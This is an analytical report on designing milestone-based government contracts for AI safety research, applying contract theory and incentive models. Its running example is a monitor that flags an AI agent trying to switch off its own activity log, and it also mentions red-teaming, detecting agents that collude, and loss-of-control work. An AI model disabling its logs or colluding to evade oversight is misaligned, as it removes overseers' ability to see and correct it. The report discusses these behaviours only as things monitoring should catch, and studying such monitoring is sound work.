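# Whether milestone-based public contracts can require meaningful AI safety work

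## What a milestone contract is and what counts as an AI safety deliverable

A milestone contract is an agreement to pay for research or development in steps. The funder, here a public body, pays for each step when the contractor, the team or firm doing the work, reaches an event or result that both sides agreed on beforehand. Governments buy defense and space technology this way, and they now also fund some AI safety research, meaning work to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. An official who drafts such a contract has to write down, before the research starts, what the contractor must show to be paid. The question is whether that written test can secure work that makes AI less dangerous, or mostly secures work that is easy to check.

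Some safety work is very easy to check. Programmers can state a property of a program as a mathematical theorem, write a proof of it in a language such as Lean, and have a computer check every step. Amazon's engineers did this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may open or edit what. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* (2024) reports that the hardest proof took 18 person-days to write, while checking all the proofs and compiling the models behind them takes 185 seconds. A funder doesn't need to follow such a proof or trust whoever wrote it, because a "kernel" of a few thousand lines of code checks it. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) explains that the kernel is small enough for people to audit completely and to rewrite in another language as a cross-check.

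Now suppose the funder wants a search for ways a new model could cause serious harm that nobody has thought of yet. A good team might look for a year and find nothing, and so might a bad one. Nobody can write the theorem, because nobody can describe the result in advance. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, use AI as their example of this difficulty: an official may know that AI systems pose risks and still have no way to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like, or how to test for one. ("Verifiable", in contract theory, means that a neutral outsider could confirm the result, which is more than the two parties both being able to see it.)

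### The parts of a milestone contract

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams for high-risk research, publishes a blank milestone agreement. DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025) includes a task description, which sets out the work, and a schedule, which attaches a fixed payment to each milestone. The companion form, DARPA's *Schedule of Milestones and Payments* (2025), is a one-page table. Each row lists a delivery date in months from the award, a title, the "exit criteria" or deliverable, and a payment. The deliverable is what the contractor hands over, such as a tool, a proof, a dataset or a report. "Exit criteria" is DARPA's name for the acceptance criterion, the written test of whether the contractor has met the milestone. The contractor proposes the task description and the schedule, including the exit criteria it will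 have to meet, and DARPA has to agree to them.

DARPA does limit that draft. A milestone has to mark the completion of a measurable event, and monthly milestones and status reports don't count. In its guidance to applicants, DARPA also wants milestones to relate directly to the program's technical metrics. Yet its own examples of measurable events include a finished test plan and a submitted final report, which are measurable only in that anyone can see whether the document has arrived. An AI safety contract could fill its whole schedule with such documents and never include a result, which the guidance about metrics is presumably meant to prevent.

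AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation arm, gives applicants a similar table in its *Customer Memorandum*. The sample first milestone is to deliver five working prototypes of the Flux Capacitor, the time-travel device from *Back to the Future*, two months after the award. It is easy to check that five prototypes arrived. Most of the difficulty in writing an acceptance criterion is in defining words like "working".

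Suppose a contractor's month-six milestone is to deliver a monitor for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The monitor should raise an alarm when an agent tries to switch off its own activity log. The contractor is paid $300,000 if the monitor meets the acceptance criterion of catching at least 90 of 100 staged attempts.

Under DARPA's form, the contractor builds the monitor, runs the test and submits a milestone report with enough detail for DARPA to confirm the result. Either DARPA's technical representative or the program manager reviews the report. The program manager designs the program, picks the teams and can change or end their projects. DARPA aims to reply in writing within fifteen calendar days, and a rejection must list the deficiencies to correct. If DARPA accepts the milestone, the contractor files an invoice in the Defense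 Department's electronic system, and the department's finance service pays within thirty days of the invoice's acceptance. Without delays, the $300,000 arrives six or seven weeks after the report. If the monitor catches only 85 attempts, DARPA owes nothing for that milestone until the contractor fixes the problem, regardless of how much the contractor spent over the six months.

The people who decide whether a milestone has been met all work for the funder. If an official would rather have the hundred attempts run by an independent evaluator, who is neither the contractor nor paid by it, the official has to write that into the schedule.

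The other parts of the contract govern whether the work continues. DARPA often splits a program into phases and funds several teams in the first one. At the end of that phase, it decides which teams to keep based on their results, the program's goals and the money available, in what many agencies call a go/no-go review. In the blank agreement, the second phase is an option that only the government can exercise. Either side can also terminate the agreement, after consulting the other, if it reasonably determines that the program will not produce beneficial results. A contractor that quits gets nothing beyond the last milestone that it completed and DARPA paid for. Both sides must approve any change to a future milestone, and a dispute that DARPA's senior officials cannot settle may go to the Court of Federal Claims.

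### Which legal instrument, and for what

Milestones can appear in more than one kind of legal agreement. US agencies follow definitions in the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021):

- An agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's own benefit or use.
- It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support someone else's work for a public purpose and does not expect to be closely involved. (With close involvement, the same arrangement is a cooperative agreement.)

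Two more instruments sit outside that statute's main categories:

- An other transaction agreement is a legally binding agreement that is none of the above, in the definition from DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff.
- A prize is a lump sum for whoever meets a published technical target or beats the other entrants, so the funder does not have to pick a team beforehand.

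Other transactions are attractive because they give officials more freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, officials can change or leave out clauses that ordinary procurement requires, including those on termination, audits, intellectual property and disputes. They also have more say over payment terms.

Ordinary procurement contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which for decades included a warning that most research contracts aim at objectives whose work or methods nobody can describe precisely in advance. The warning appears in Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a marked-up copy of the old text. The law firm WSGR counted six references of this kind and noted that a 2025 rewrite removed them all. The firm believes agencies now face fewer limits when they contract for research. That may well be right,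 but research is still as hard to describe in advance as it was before the rewrite.

A contract for safety research also differs from a contract to buy an AI system with safety conditions attached. A city that buys a chatbot for its benefits office may insist on testing, record-keeping and human review, but these are conditions on the product. A funder of safety research receives a finding, a tool or an argument about risk, and may never own an AI system. The European Union has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems. Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses are not a full contract and contain no conditions on acceptance or payment, which are the conditions that matter most to an official writing milestones.

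### The main kinds of AI safety work

"AI safety research" covers work that ends in very different deliverables.

- Evaluations measure what a model can do or is inclined to do. The European Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium to spend three years on risk models, thresholds and tests for one danger, that AI could help people produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. FAR.AI Staff (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, describe the work, which their nonprofit leads.
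- Robustness work makes a model hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. An example would be a training method after which a model still refuses dangerous requests when skilled testers have spent a week trying to trick it.
- Interpretability research looks at the numbers a model computes between its input and its answer, to find out how it arrives at the answer. A typical deliverable is a probe, a small program that reads those numbers and flags answers that conflict with information the model holds internally.
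- Formal verification proves properties of software. One of the Cedar theorems is that if any "forbid" rule applies to a request, the software always denies the request.
- Oversight of AI agents means watching and limiting models that act by themselves. The invented log monitor belongs here, and so do methods for detecting groups of agents that act together maliciously, a priority in Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*.
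- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. A hospital might ask for an argument that a model can safely manage appointments because it has no access to medical records and a member of staff confirms every cancellation.

Real contracts mix these. The European consortium must brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents, and it must also do red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is useful for both evaluation and robustness. The consortium won one of six lots in a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Another lot covers loss of control, where it is much harder to agree on what finished work would look like. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, had already won an award for biological evaluations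 from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026), so at least this type of deliverable has found more than one public buyer.

### What makes a deliverable meaningful

In this report, a deliverable is meaningful if it meets two conditions. First, producing it lowers the risk from AI or improves somebody's decision about that risk. Second, a team could not pass the acceptance criterion without lowering the risk or, where the purpose is to inform a decision, without leaving the decision-maker better informed. The second condition applies to the acceptance test rather than the work, so an excellent monitor fails it if a useless monitor would have passed the same test of a hundred attempts.

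The part about decisions is there because a lot of safety work doesn't reduce risk directly. The British government paid about £64,000 for a review of how its AI Security Institute assesses risk, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a public contract notice. The review is worth the money if the institute judges risks better afterwards, or has better grounds for keeping its methods. If such a contract required only that a report arrive on time, the contractor could fulfil it without teaching the institute anything.

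Even a machine-checked proof can fail the second condition. de Moura describes an experiment in which Kim Morrison, a research engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had the AI model Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. Claude then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. A computer can check that proof without human judgment, but the theorem alone is a weak acceptance criterion, since a program that leaves data unchanged at both steps would satisfy it. In Morrison's workflow, the converted library also had to pass zlib's existing tests, which should rule out such a program.

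It did not catch everything. In April 2026 a programmer had another Claude agent test the library with fuzzing tools, which feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, reports that after 105 million runs the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program, because the part that reads archive headers had no proofs. It also found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

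If a funder had wanted compression software that attackers cannot crash, and had paid on the strength of that theorem, the contractor would have passed honestly, but the 156-byte file would still have crashed the software. The theorem covers only data produced by the library's own compressor, which an attacker has no reason to send. The conversion still reduced some other risks. kirancodes calls the absence of memory errors the remarkable result, though Claude's own assessment of the code credited the Lean language's design for it. Whether the deliverable was meaningful depends on which risk the funder cared about, so the contract has to name that risk before anybody can judge the test.

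In a search for unknown harms, the first condition is the easier one to meet. If capable people look hard and find nothing, the result can still be meaningful, because the official deciding about the model's release knows more than before. But a team that barely looked can hand in the same report, so the funder has to check what the team tried, for how long, and perhaps whether it noticed a flaw the funder had planted. Paying only for harms found would screen out the lazy team, but a diligent team that examined a safe model would earn nothing.

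## Sorting safety work by what a contract can specify

A contract for such a search can specify how many weeks the team works and when the report is due, but not what the report will contain. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some future situations or aspects of quality unspecified, and they have argued for four decades about how much harm these gaps do. The argument matters to officials because better drafting closes some gaps, while others need a different remedy, such as a right to decide later or a government lab that does the work itself.

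### Why contracts have gaps

Nearly every contract is incomplete, including very simple ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. (Their main subject is a parallel problem, that the designers of an AI system can't write down everything they want from it.)

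Economists and lawyers have given several reasons for gaps in contracts. People fail to think of everything, or they decide that covering an unlikely event isn't worth the lawyers' time. Sometimes they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. One party may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something it knows. For example, a contractor whose log monitor works badly on agents that write in Chinese has little reason to propose a clause about Chinese, and under DARPA's form the contractor drafts the exit criteria.

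A longer contract isn't always better. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argued that parties leave some gaps on purpose because explicit clauses can make renegotiation harder, according to their abstract as reprinted in the Organizations and Markets blog post *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013).

For research contracts, the most troublesome gap is quality that both parties can see but neither can prove. A program manager who has spent six months with a red team usually knows whether its attacks are imaginative, and so does the team, but a judge reading the file would not. Contract theorists call such quality observable but not verifiable, and it makes a clause that pays for imaginative attacks almost impossible to enforce in court. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit the distinction to Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which started the formal theory of incomplete contracts.

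Safety research often has a worse problem, because nobody can observe its quality. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 staged attempts, neither the agency nor the contractor knows whether it would catch a real attempt by a more capable AI agent next year. Grossman and Hart's model doesn't cover this case, because its two managers share all the relevant information and just can't prove it to a court.

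### Hold-up and the right to decide

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses the example of a power plant next to a coal mine to show what gaps in a contract can cost. The plant signs a long contract for pure coal, but nobody can list all the possible impurities. Ten years later, the one that matters is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract may well permit it. The plant can offer to pay extra for cleaner coal, but the mine can ask a very high price because bringing in coal from elsewhere is expensive, a problem economists call hold-up.

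In the theory, the two sides do strike a deal, and the plant gets its cleaner coal. The loss comes earlier, when the plant's owner foresees the bargaining and builds equally far from several mines, even though that raises transport costs.

The same thing can happen to the contractor that built the log monitor. Suppose it could adapt the tool to the agency's secure computers for $200,000. The adaptation would make the tool worth $300,000 more to the agency but no more to anyone else, and the contract doesn't cover it because nobody could describe it in advance. Once the contractor has spent the money, the agency can bargain over the price. If they split the $300,000 evenly, the contractor gets $150,000 for work that cost it $200,000. The contractor expects this, so it never does the work, and a net gain of $100,000 is lost. In general, if an investment costs *c*, adds *v* in value and earns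 the investor a share *s* of *v*, the investor goes ahead only when *sv* is greater than *c*, although the investment is worth making whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

One remedy would be for the contract to include a procedure for revising the price. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that such procedures can do much less than one would hope, because the parties can always cancel the contract and negotiate a new one.

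Grossman and Hart looked instead at who decides when the contract doesn't cover a situation. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the printing press. They call the right to make such decisions a residual right of control, and they more or less define ownership as holding these rights. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order the mine to supply low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, needs permission to try a cheaper method and expects the owner to take part of the gain, so the manager has less reason to look for one. In general, transferring control gives the party that gains it more reason to invest and the party that loses it less.

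The assets in a safety contract include the test set, the code and the data. If a new AI model comes out in month five, someone has to decide whether to run the hundred staged attempts again on it. If the agency owns the attempts, it can give them to another team instead of paying whatever the contractor asks, so a sentence about who owns the test set may be more useful than another page of acceptance criteria. Ownership helps less when research depends on what a few people know. Hart points out that the plant gains little from buying the mine if the mine's manager is indispensable, because the manager can then demand a huge raise. Similarly, if only three people understand an interpretability tool, owning the code gives the agency little control over it.

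A milestone can also transfer control instead of money. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of start-up investments, where the investor often gains votes or board control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. As the firm does better, the founder keeps or regains more control. A go/no-go review is a cruder version of this. The agency only needs a measure good enough to decide when to step in, which is much easier than measuring everything the work is worth.

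### Could a cleverer contract close the gaps?

In the hold-up story, the power plant's owner can't describe the problems that will arise, yet can foresee how much they will cost. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that people with that much foresight don't need to describe the problems. They can write a contract about what each side will gain or lose, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

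In their example, a seller will supply a good that is worth a known amount to the buyer if it is the right good and nothing otherwise, but nobody yet knows what the right good is. The buyer and seller agree that the seller will describe a good later, and the buyer will either pay the full amount or reject it and pay nothing. This gives the seller every reason to find the right good, and an upfront payment can divide the gains. An agency could sign a similar contract for "a safety tool of the contractor's choosing". But if renegotiation is possible, the agency could reject a good tool and then offer half price, so the contract also needs a way to deter the agency from doing this.

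Economists have designed procedures for that. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through one in which a good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. Both parties know which, no court does, and the aim is for the buyer to pay the true value. The buyer starts by announcing a value:

- If the buyer announces 14, it pays 14 and the deal is done.
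- If it announces 10 and the seller doesn't object, it pays 10.
- If the seller objects, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If it buys, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If it refuses, the seller pays 9 to the third party and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer announces 10. If the seller objects, the buyer loses the fine of 9 whatever it does next. Buying at 6 then gains it 8, while the coin toss is worth only 7, so it buys. The seller therefore objects, because it gets 15 by objecting and only 10 by staying silent. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas an honest announcement would have left it with zero. If the good really is worth 10, buying at 6 gains the buyer 4 and the coin toss is worth 5, so the buyer refuses to buy and the seller loses by objecting. Both sides do best by being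 honest, and the court only has to observe announcements and payments.

Maskin and Tirole proved that procedures of this type work in a wide range of cases. If the parties can put probabilities on their future gains, both learn the facts later, and neither can reopen the contract, then being unable to describe the future doesn't leave them worse off. Maskin and Tirole were arguing that theorists of incomplete contracts hadn't explained why contracts are incomplete, not recommending that anybody sign such a contract.

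One exception to their theorem bears directly on safety research. In it, a worker makes a widget whose quality depends partly on luck. The widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not. Nobody cares about the color, but it is perfect evidence of effort, so a contract that pays for blue widgets protects a hard worker from bad luck. If nobody foresees the colors, the contract can't mention them, and the parties can't recover the information afterwards by asking each other what the widget is worth. The buyer then has to pay by quality, so the worker bears the risk. Like the color, a red team's log of the attacks it tried is evidence of effort even where it adds nothing to the value of the final report, so the official has to ask for it before the work starts.

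### The replies to Maskin and Tirole

One objection is that the buyer and seller would renegotiate. The procedure deters lying by sending money to a third party, but after a lie both would rather tear up the contract and share that money. Maskin and Tirole answer that the parties could register the contract publicly and promise a large payment to whichever of them exposes a second, secret deal. They add that if at least one party dislikes risk, a fine of random size, paid to the other party, can replace the payment to an outsider.

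In *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998), Hart and Moore built a model to give the theory a sound basis again, and Segal published a related model in 1999. Hart later said that these models restore the role of ownership if neither party minds risk, no third party is available, and the parties can always renegotiate. He calls these assumptions strong and admits he is not comfortable with them. They also fit safety contracts poorly, since a small nonprofit with a few months of cash cares a great deal about risk.

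The reply from Aghion and colleagues is more damaging. They let each party receive a signal about the good's value. Both signals are almost certainly right, but the buyer's is far less likely to be wrong than the seller's. Suppose the seller expects buyers to tell the truth. If a buyer whose signal is high announces a low value, the seller concludes that the buyer's signal was low, defers to it as the better signal and doesn't object. The buyer therefore gains by lying, so buyers won't always tell the truth, even if the chance of a wrong signal is tiny. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that this allows too many kinds of uncertainty, because people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. That objection is reasonable for a buyer of coal but less convincing for a buyer of safety tools, who may not know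 what a tool is worth because nobody knows whether it will work.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested such a procedure in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. Participants did not tell the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when everybody knew exactly what the good was worth. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart knew of no real contract that used such a procedure, and he concluded that people aren't as rational as the models require.

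Maskin and Tirole were right that being unable to describe something in advance doesn't explain enough by itself. An agency can sometimes agree now to pay for something it can't yet describe, provided both sides will later recognize it and roughly agree on its worth. Much safety research falls far short of that condition. Two competent people can examine the same interpretability tool for a month and disagree about whether it does anything useful, so it still matters a great deal who has the right to decide, whatever one thinks of the formal foundations.

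### When the government should do the research itself

An agency has the most control when it hires the researchers itself. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled the choice between hiring employees and contracting out, with prisons as their main case. Whoever runs the prison can look for ways to improve quality and cut costs. A private contractor has stronger incentives than a government employee to do both, but it cuts costs too eagerly because it ignores the harm to any quality that the contract doesn't cover.

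Hart says in his lecture that contracts with private prisons are elaborate, with terms on food, hygiene, health care and education. They are much weaker on the use of force and the quality of the guards, so a company can save money by hiring cheap guards who respond badly to violence. A government that runs its own prison can forbid this. Hart and colleagues cite some evidence of more violence in private prisons.

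Renegotiation doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a red-teaming contractor finds that it can replace its experienced testers with an automated script. This would save it $100,000, make the findings worth $150,000 less to the agency and break no clause in the contract. The agency would rather pay the contractor to keep the testers, and if they split the difference between those two amounts, it pays $125,000. The testers stay, but the contractor has made $125,000 by finding a way to do worse work. If the script took $20,000 to develop, that money was wasted, and the contractor has a strong incentive to look for other ways to cut quality.

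Hart and colleagues find the case for private contractors weak in maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most. The case is stronger for halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem and new ideas about rehabilitation are more valuable. By the same reasoning, they would contract out garbage collection but not the army, the police or foreign policy.

AI safety work divides in a similar way. Tests of a new model's ability to help build biological weapons resemble the maximum-security prison. The agency needs the same careful work each time, a shortcut that saves money is hard to notice, and the harm from a missed danger could be enormous. That favors government staff, at least for choosing the tests, guarding the questions and judging the results. New interpretability methods are closer to the halfway house. Good ideas could come from anywhere, and a researcher who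 needs a superior's permission to pursue one may not bother. In a search for unknown risks, shortcuts are hard to notice and most of the value comes from imagination, so the theory doesn't clearly favor either staff or contractors. An agency with enough money might keep a small team of its own and pay outsiders to search as well.

Nonprofit status and competition among contractors only partly weaken the case for doing safety work in government. Many contractors are nonprofits, which have no shareholders to enrich, but Hart argues in the case of prisons that a nonprofit can still turn its savings into higher salaries. The incentive to cut costs is therefore weaker but still present. Hart also says competition helps in schools and hospitals, where customers notice poor quality and leave. A single public buyer that can't tell a good search from a poor one gets little of this benefit, however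 many teams bid.

The model may also be too favorable to government. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects that Hart and colleagues simply assume that government managers are easier to replace than private ones. It instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control rights and their softer budgets, meaning roughly that somebody will cover their overspending. A government lab also has the problem of the indispensable mine manager, because the right to give orders to its best red-teamer isn't worth much if that person threatens to leave for an AI company.

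### Three questions for each deliverable

Most contracts will buy the work from outside, so the official needs to know how much of it a milestone can capture. Three questions help to sort the candidates:

- Can the contract describe the deliverable before the work starts?
- Can an outsider check it?
- Does passing the check imply that the risk is lower or, where the purpose is to inform a decision, that the decision-maker knows more?

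Contract theory covers description and checking at length but offers much less on risk, because the buyer in its models knows, or at least finds out, what the good is worth to it. The table applies all three questions to seven kinds of deliverable. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a negative result is a finding that a method doesn't work or that an expected effect is absent.

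| Deliverable | Describable before the work starts? | Can an outsider check it? | Does passing imply lower risk or a better decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proof | Yes, as a theorem | Yes, by running the proof checker | Only for the property in the theorem |
| Robustness score | Yes, as a success rate against a type of attack | Yes, if the tester uses attacks that are new to the contractor | For similar attacks, but real attackers will try others |
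| Interpretability tool | Partly: the task, but not what the tool will find | Partly: on models with a planted fault | Only if the tool also finds faults that nobody planted |
| Evaluation suite | Mostly: the topics and the number of tests | Partly: anybody can run it, but a low score may mean that the tests missed an ability | Only if the tests are sound and somebody acts on the scores |
| Safety argument for a frontier model | Partly: the claim and the format, but not the evidence | Partly: an expert can test each step and still overlook a missing danger | Only if the reviewer is competent and free to reject it |
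| Negative result | The experiment, but not its outcome | Mostly, by repeating the experiment | Yes, if the trial was fair and somebody would otherwise have relied on the method |
| Search for unknown risks | Only the effort and the methods | The record of the work, but not what the team missed | Yes if it finds something real, weakly if it finds nothing |

These answers are judgments about typical cases, and a good contract can improve some of them. The software proof is the easiest deliverable to describe and check, but the compression library from the previous section had a valid proof and crashed on a 156-byte file. None of the deliverables is certain to reduce risk. The proof and the robustness score reduce it only if the official picked the right property or the right attacks, which depends partly on drafting skill. Whether the evaluation suite and the safety argument reduce risk also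 depends on people outside the contract. For example, an excellent set of tests reduces no risk if the company that built the model has already decided to release it.

A negative result suits a contract better than its reputation suggests. An agency can describe the experiment, have another team repeat it, and avoid relying on a monitor that doesn't work. It only has to make sure that payment doesn't depend on success. If the $300,000 is due only when the monitor catches 90 attempts, a contractor that discovers in month four that the approach is hopeless has a strong reason to keep this to itself and look for some way to reach 90.

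For work lower in the table, the official has to rely more on terms other than the result. For the search, the official can require a log of every attack, name the people who will do the work, and reserve the right to redirect them when something odd turns up. These terms can be written down and mostly verified, though a contractor could comply with all of them and still search without much thought. Mixing rows in one contract is also risky, because if an agency orders a robustness score and an open-ended search together and ties payment to the score, it should expect the team to spend most of its time on the score.

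## Setting the size of the payment

The more money the agency ties to the score, the more a team will neglect the open-ended search. An official has to choose two amounts, although DARPA's form has only one column for them. The total fee has to be high enough for the contractor to take the job. The part of the fee that varies with the measured result determines what the team focuses on. Suppose the log monitor catches 85 of 100 staged attempts with two weeks to go. If $300,000 of the fee depends on catching five more, or $60,000 each, only an unusually principled team would spend those two weeks looking for dangers that aren't in the test.

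### Why a fixed fee can beat a bonus

The standard model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from an argument about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the exam, and preferred a plain salary. (In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a ninth-grade teacher who had passed test answers to her geography students to improve her own rating.)

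Economists' main reason at the time for keeping bonuses small was that bonuses expose people to bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that opponents of tying teachers' bonuses to test scores could be right even if the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher doesn't mind risk.

In their model, the teacher divides effort between a task that the school can measure and one that it can't. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The teacher puts effort into each task until a little more is no longer worth the trouble, so a higher rate draws more effort into test preparation. Its effect on the other teaching depends on how the two tasks interact:

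- If more test preparation makes an hour of other teaching more of a burden, because the day is short and the teacher is tired, the tasks compete, and stronger pay for the measured one reduces the unmeasured one.
- If neither task affects the burden of the other, the unmeasured work stays where it was.
- If each task makes the other easier, stronger pay for the measured one increases both.

People often shorten this to "whatever you don't measure gets neglected", which leaves out the condition that matters. The model also assumes that teachers do some unmeasured work without extra pay, because otherwise there would be no unmeasured work to neglect.

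In an extreme case, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed that contracts for home remodeling rarely reward finishing on time, though such clauses are common in commercial construction. Suppose a remodeling job is worthless without attention to detail, nobody can measure that attention, and time spent on it can't be spent on speed. Any bonus for speed would then lead the builder to spend every hour on speed. With a fixed fee, the builder will still willingly work up to some number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for care. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the deadline anyway.

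### A worked example with invented numbers

Let *m* be the effort a safety team puts into measured work, such as raising the monitor's score, and *h* the effort it puts into hard-to-verify work, such as searching for unknown dangers. The agency pays *b* per unit of *m*. The team values each unit of *h* at *k* because of its own motivation. Effort costs the team ½(*m*² + *h*²) + γ*mh*, where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the two tasks compete.

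The team picks *m* and *h* to make *bm* + *kh* minus that cost as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of either task costs exactly what it brings in, so *m* + γ*h* = *b* and *h* + γ*m* = *k*. Solving the two equations gives

*m* = (*b* − γ*k*)/(1 − γ²) and *h* = (*k* − γ*b*)/(1 − γ²),

as long as neither is negative. Let *k* be 0.6, and suppose the agency values the work at *m* + 3*h*, so that a unit of search is worth three units of score.

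| Pay per unit, *b* | *m* if γ = 0.5 | *h* if γ = 0.5 | Value if γ = 0.5 | *m* if γ = 0 | *h* if γ = 0 | Value if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

When the tasks compete, the agency's payments for measured work rise from zero to 0.24 and then to 1.44, and it gets a third less value for its money. When they don't compete, the search stays at 0.6 whatever the agency pays for the score. A higher *b* reduces *h* whenever γ is above zero, but in this example it reduces total value only when γ is above one third, because the search is worth three times as much as the measured work. An official can therefore accept a little neglect of the search if the measured work is valuable enough.

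Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for the best rate, counting the team's costs and satisfaction along with the funder's gains:

best rate = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets harder as the team does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing one makes the other harder. The term rσ² combines the team's dislike of risk with the noise in the test. With the numbers above and no risk, the formula becomes 1 − 3γ, so the best rate is 1 if the tasks don't compete (γ = 0) and 0.4 if γ is 0.2. At γ = 0.5 the formula turns negative, which in practice means paying nothing for the score. With γ at 0.2, a noisy test and a risk-averse team (rσ² = 1) would cut the rate from 0.4 to about 0.2.

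Unlike this model, a real milestone pays a lump sum at a threshold. The pressure is strong just below 90 catches and disappears above it, so a team that passes early can go back to the search. This is a reason not to set the threshold at the limit of what the team can do.

### When the measure and the value come apart

Measured tasks can cause problems too. George Baker's 1992 paper *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* models a single job in which the measured result only sometimes tracks the value of the work, and the worker knows when it does. This is close to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

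Suppose a red team earns a point for each flaw it reports. In an easy week, when an obvious kind of flaw is widespread, a unit of effort adds three points to the score but only one unit of value to the agency. In a hard week, it adds one point to the score and three units of value. Over the two weeks, a unit of effort adds an average of two to each, so an official who checked only the averages would not see that the team works hardest in the easy week, when its effort is least valuable. If effort *a* costs ½*a*² and the agency pays 1 per point, the team puts in 3 units of effort in the easy week and 1 in the hard week, producing value of 6 at a cost of 5, for a net gain of 1. The best rate is 0.6 per point, which raises the net gain to 1.8. If the agency could tell the weeks apart and direct the work accordingly, the net gain would be 5.

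In general, with this kind of cost, the best rate is the average product of the two effects divided by the average squared effect on the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is another form of their own problem, since effort in easy weeks and effort in hard weeks are two tasks that the funder can't tell apart. A lower rate reduces the loss, but most of it remains until somebody finds a better measure.

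### What happened in factories, schools and universities

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in five Chinese factories that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected quality only lightly, and they couldn't trace a faulty unit to the person who made it. The researchers offered output bonuses worth about 40% of base pay and secretly hired inspectors who checked every unit and recorded its maker. Across 126 workers, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

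The damage was mostly among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece rates raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant rise in defects. The journal version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) also found a significant trade-off only among the flat-rate workers. The bonus barely changed what the piece-rate workers did, and their quality may have suffered long before the experiment began, so these results don't show that piece rates protect quality. By analogy, an agency should worry most about a research group that has been funded by grants and is now signing its first contract with money tied to a score.

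In the same experiment, an encouraging letter with no money attached raised output by 9%, which suggests that a milestone may not need a large payment behind it.

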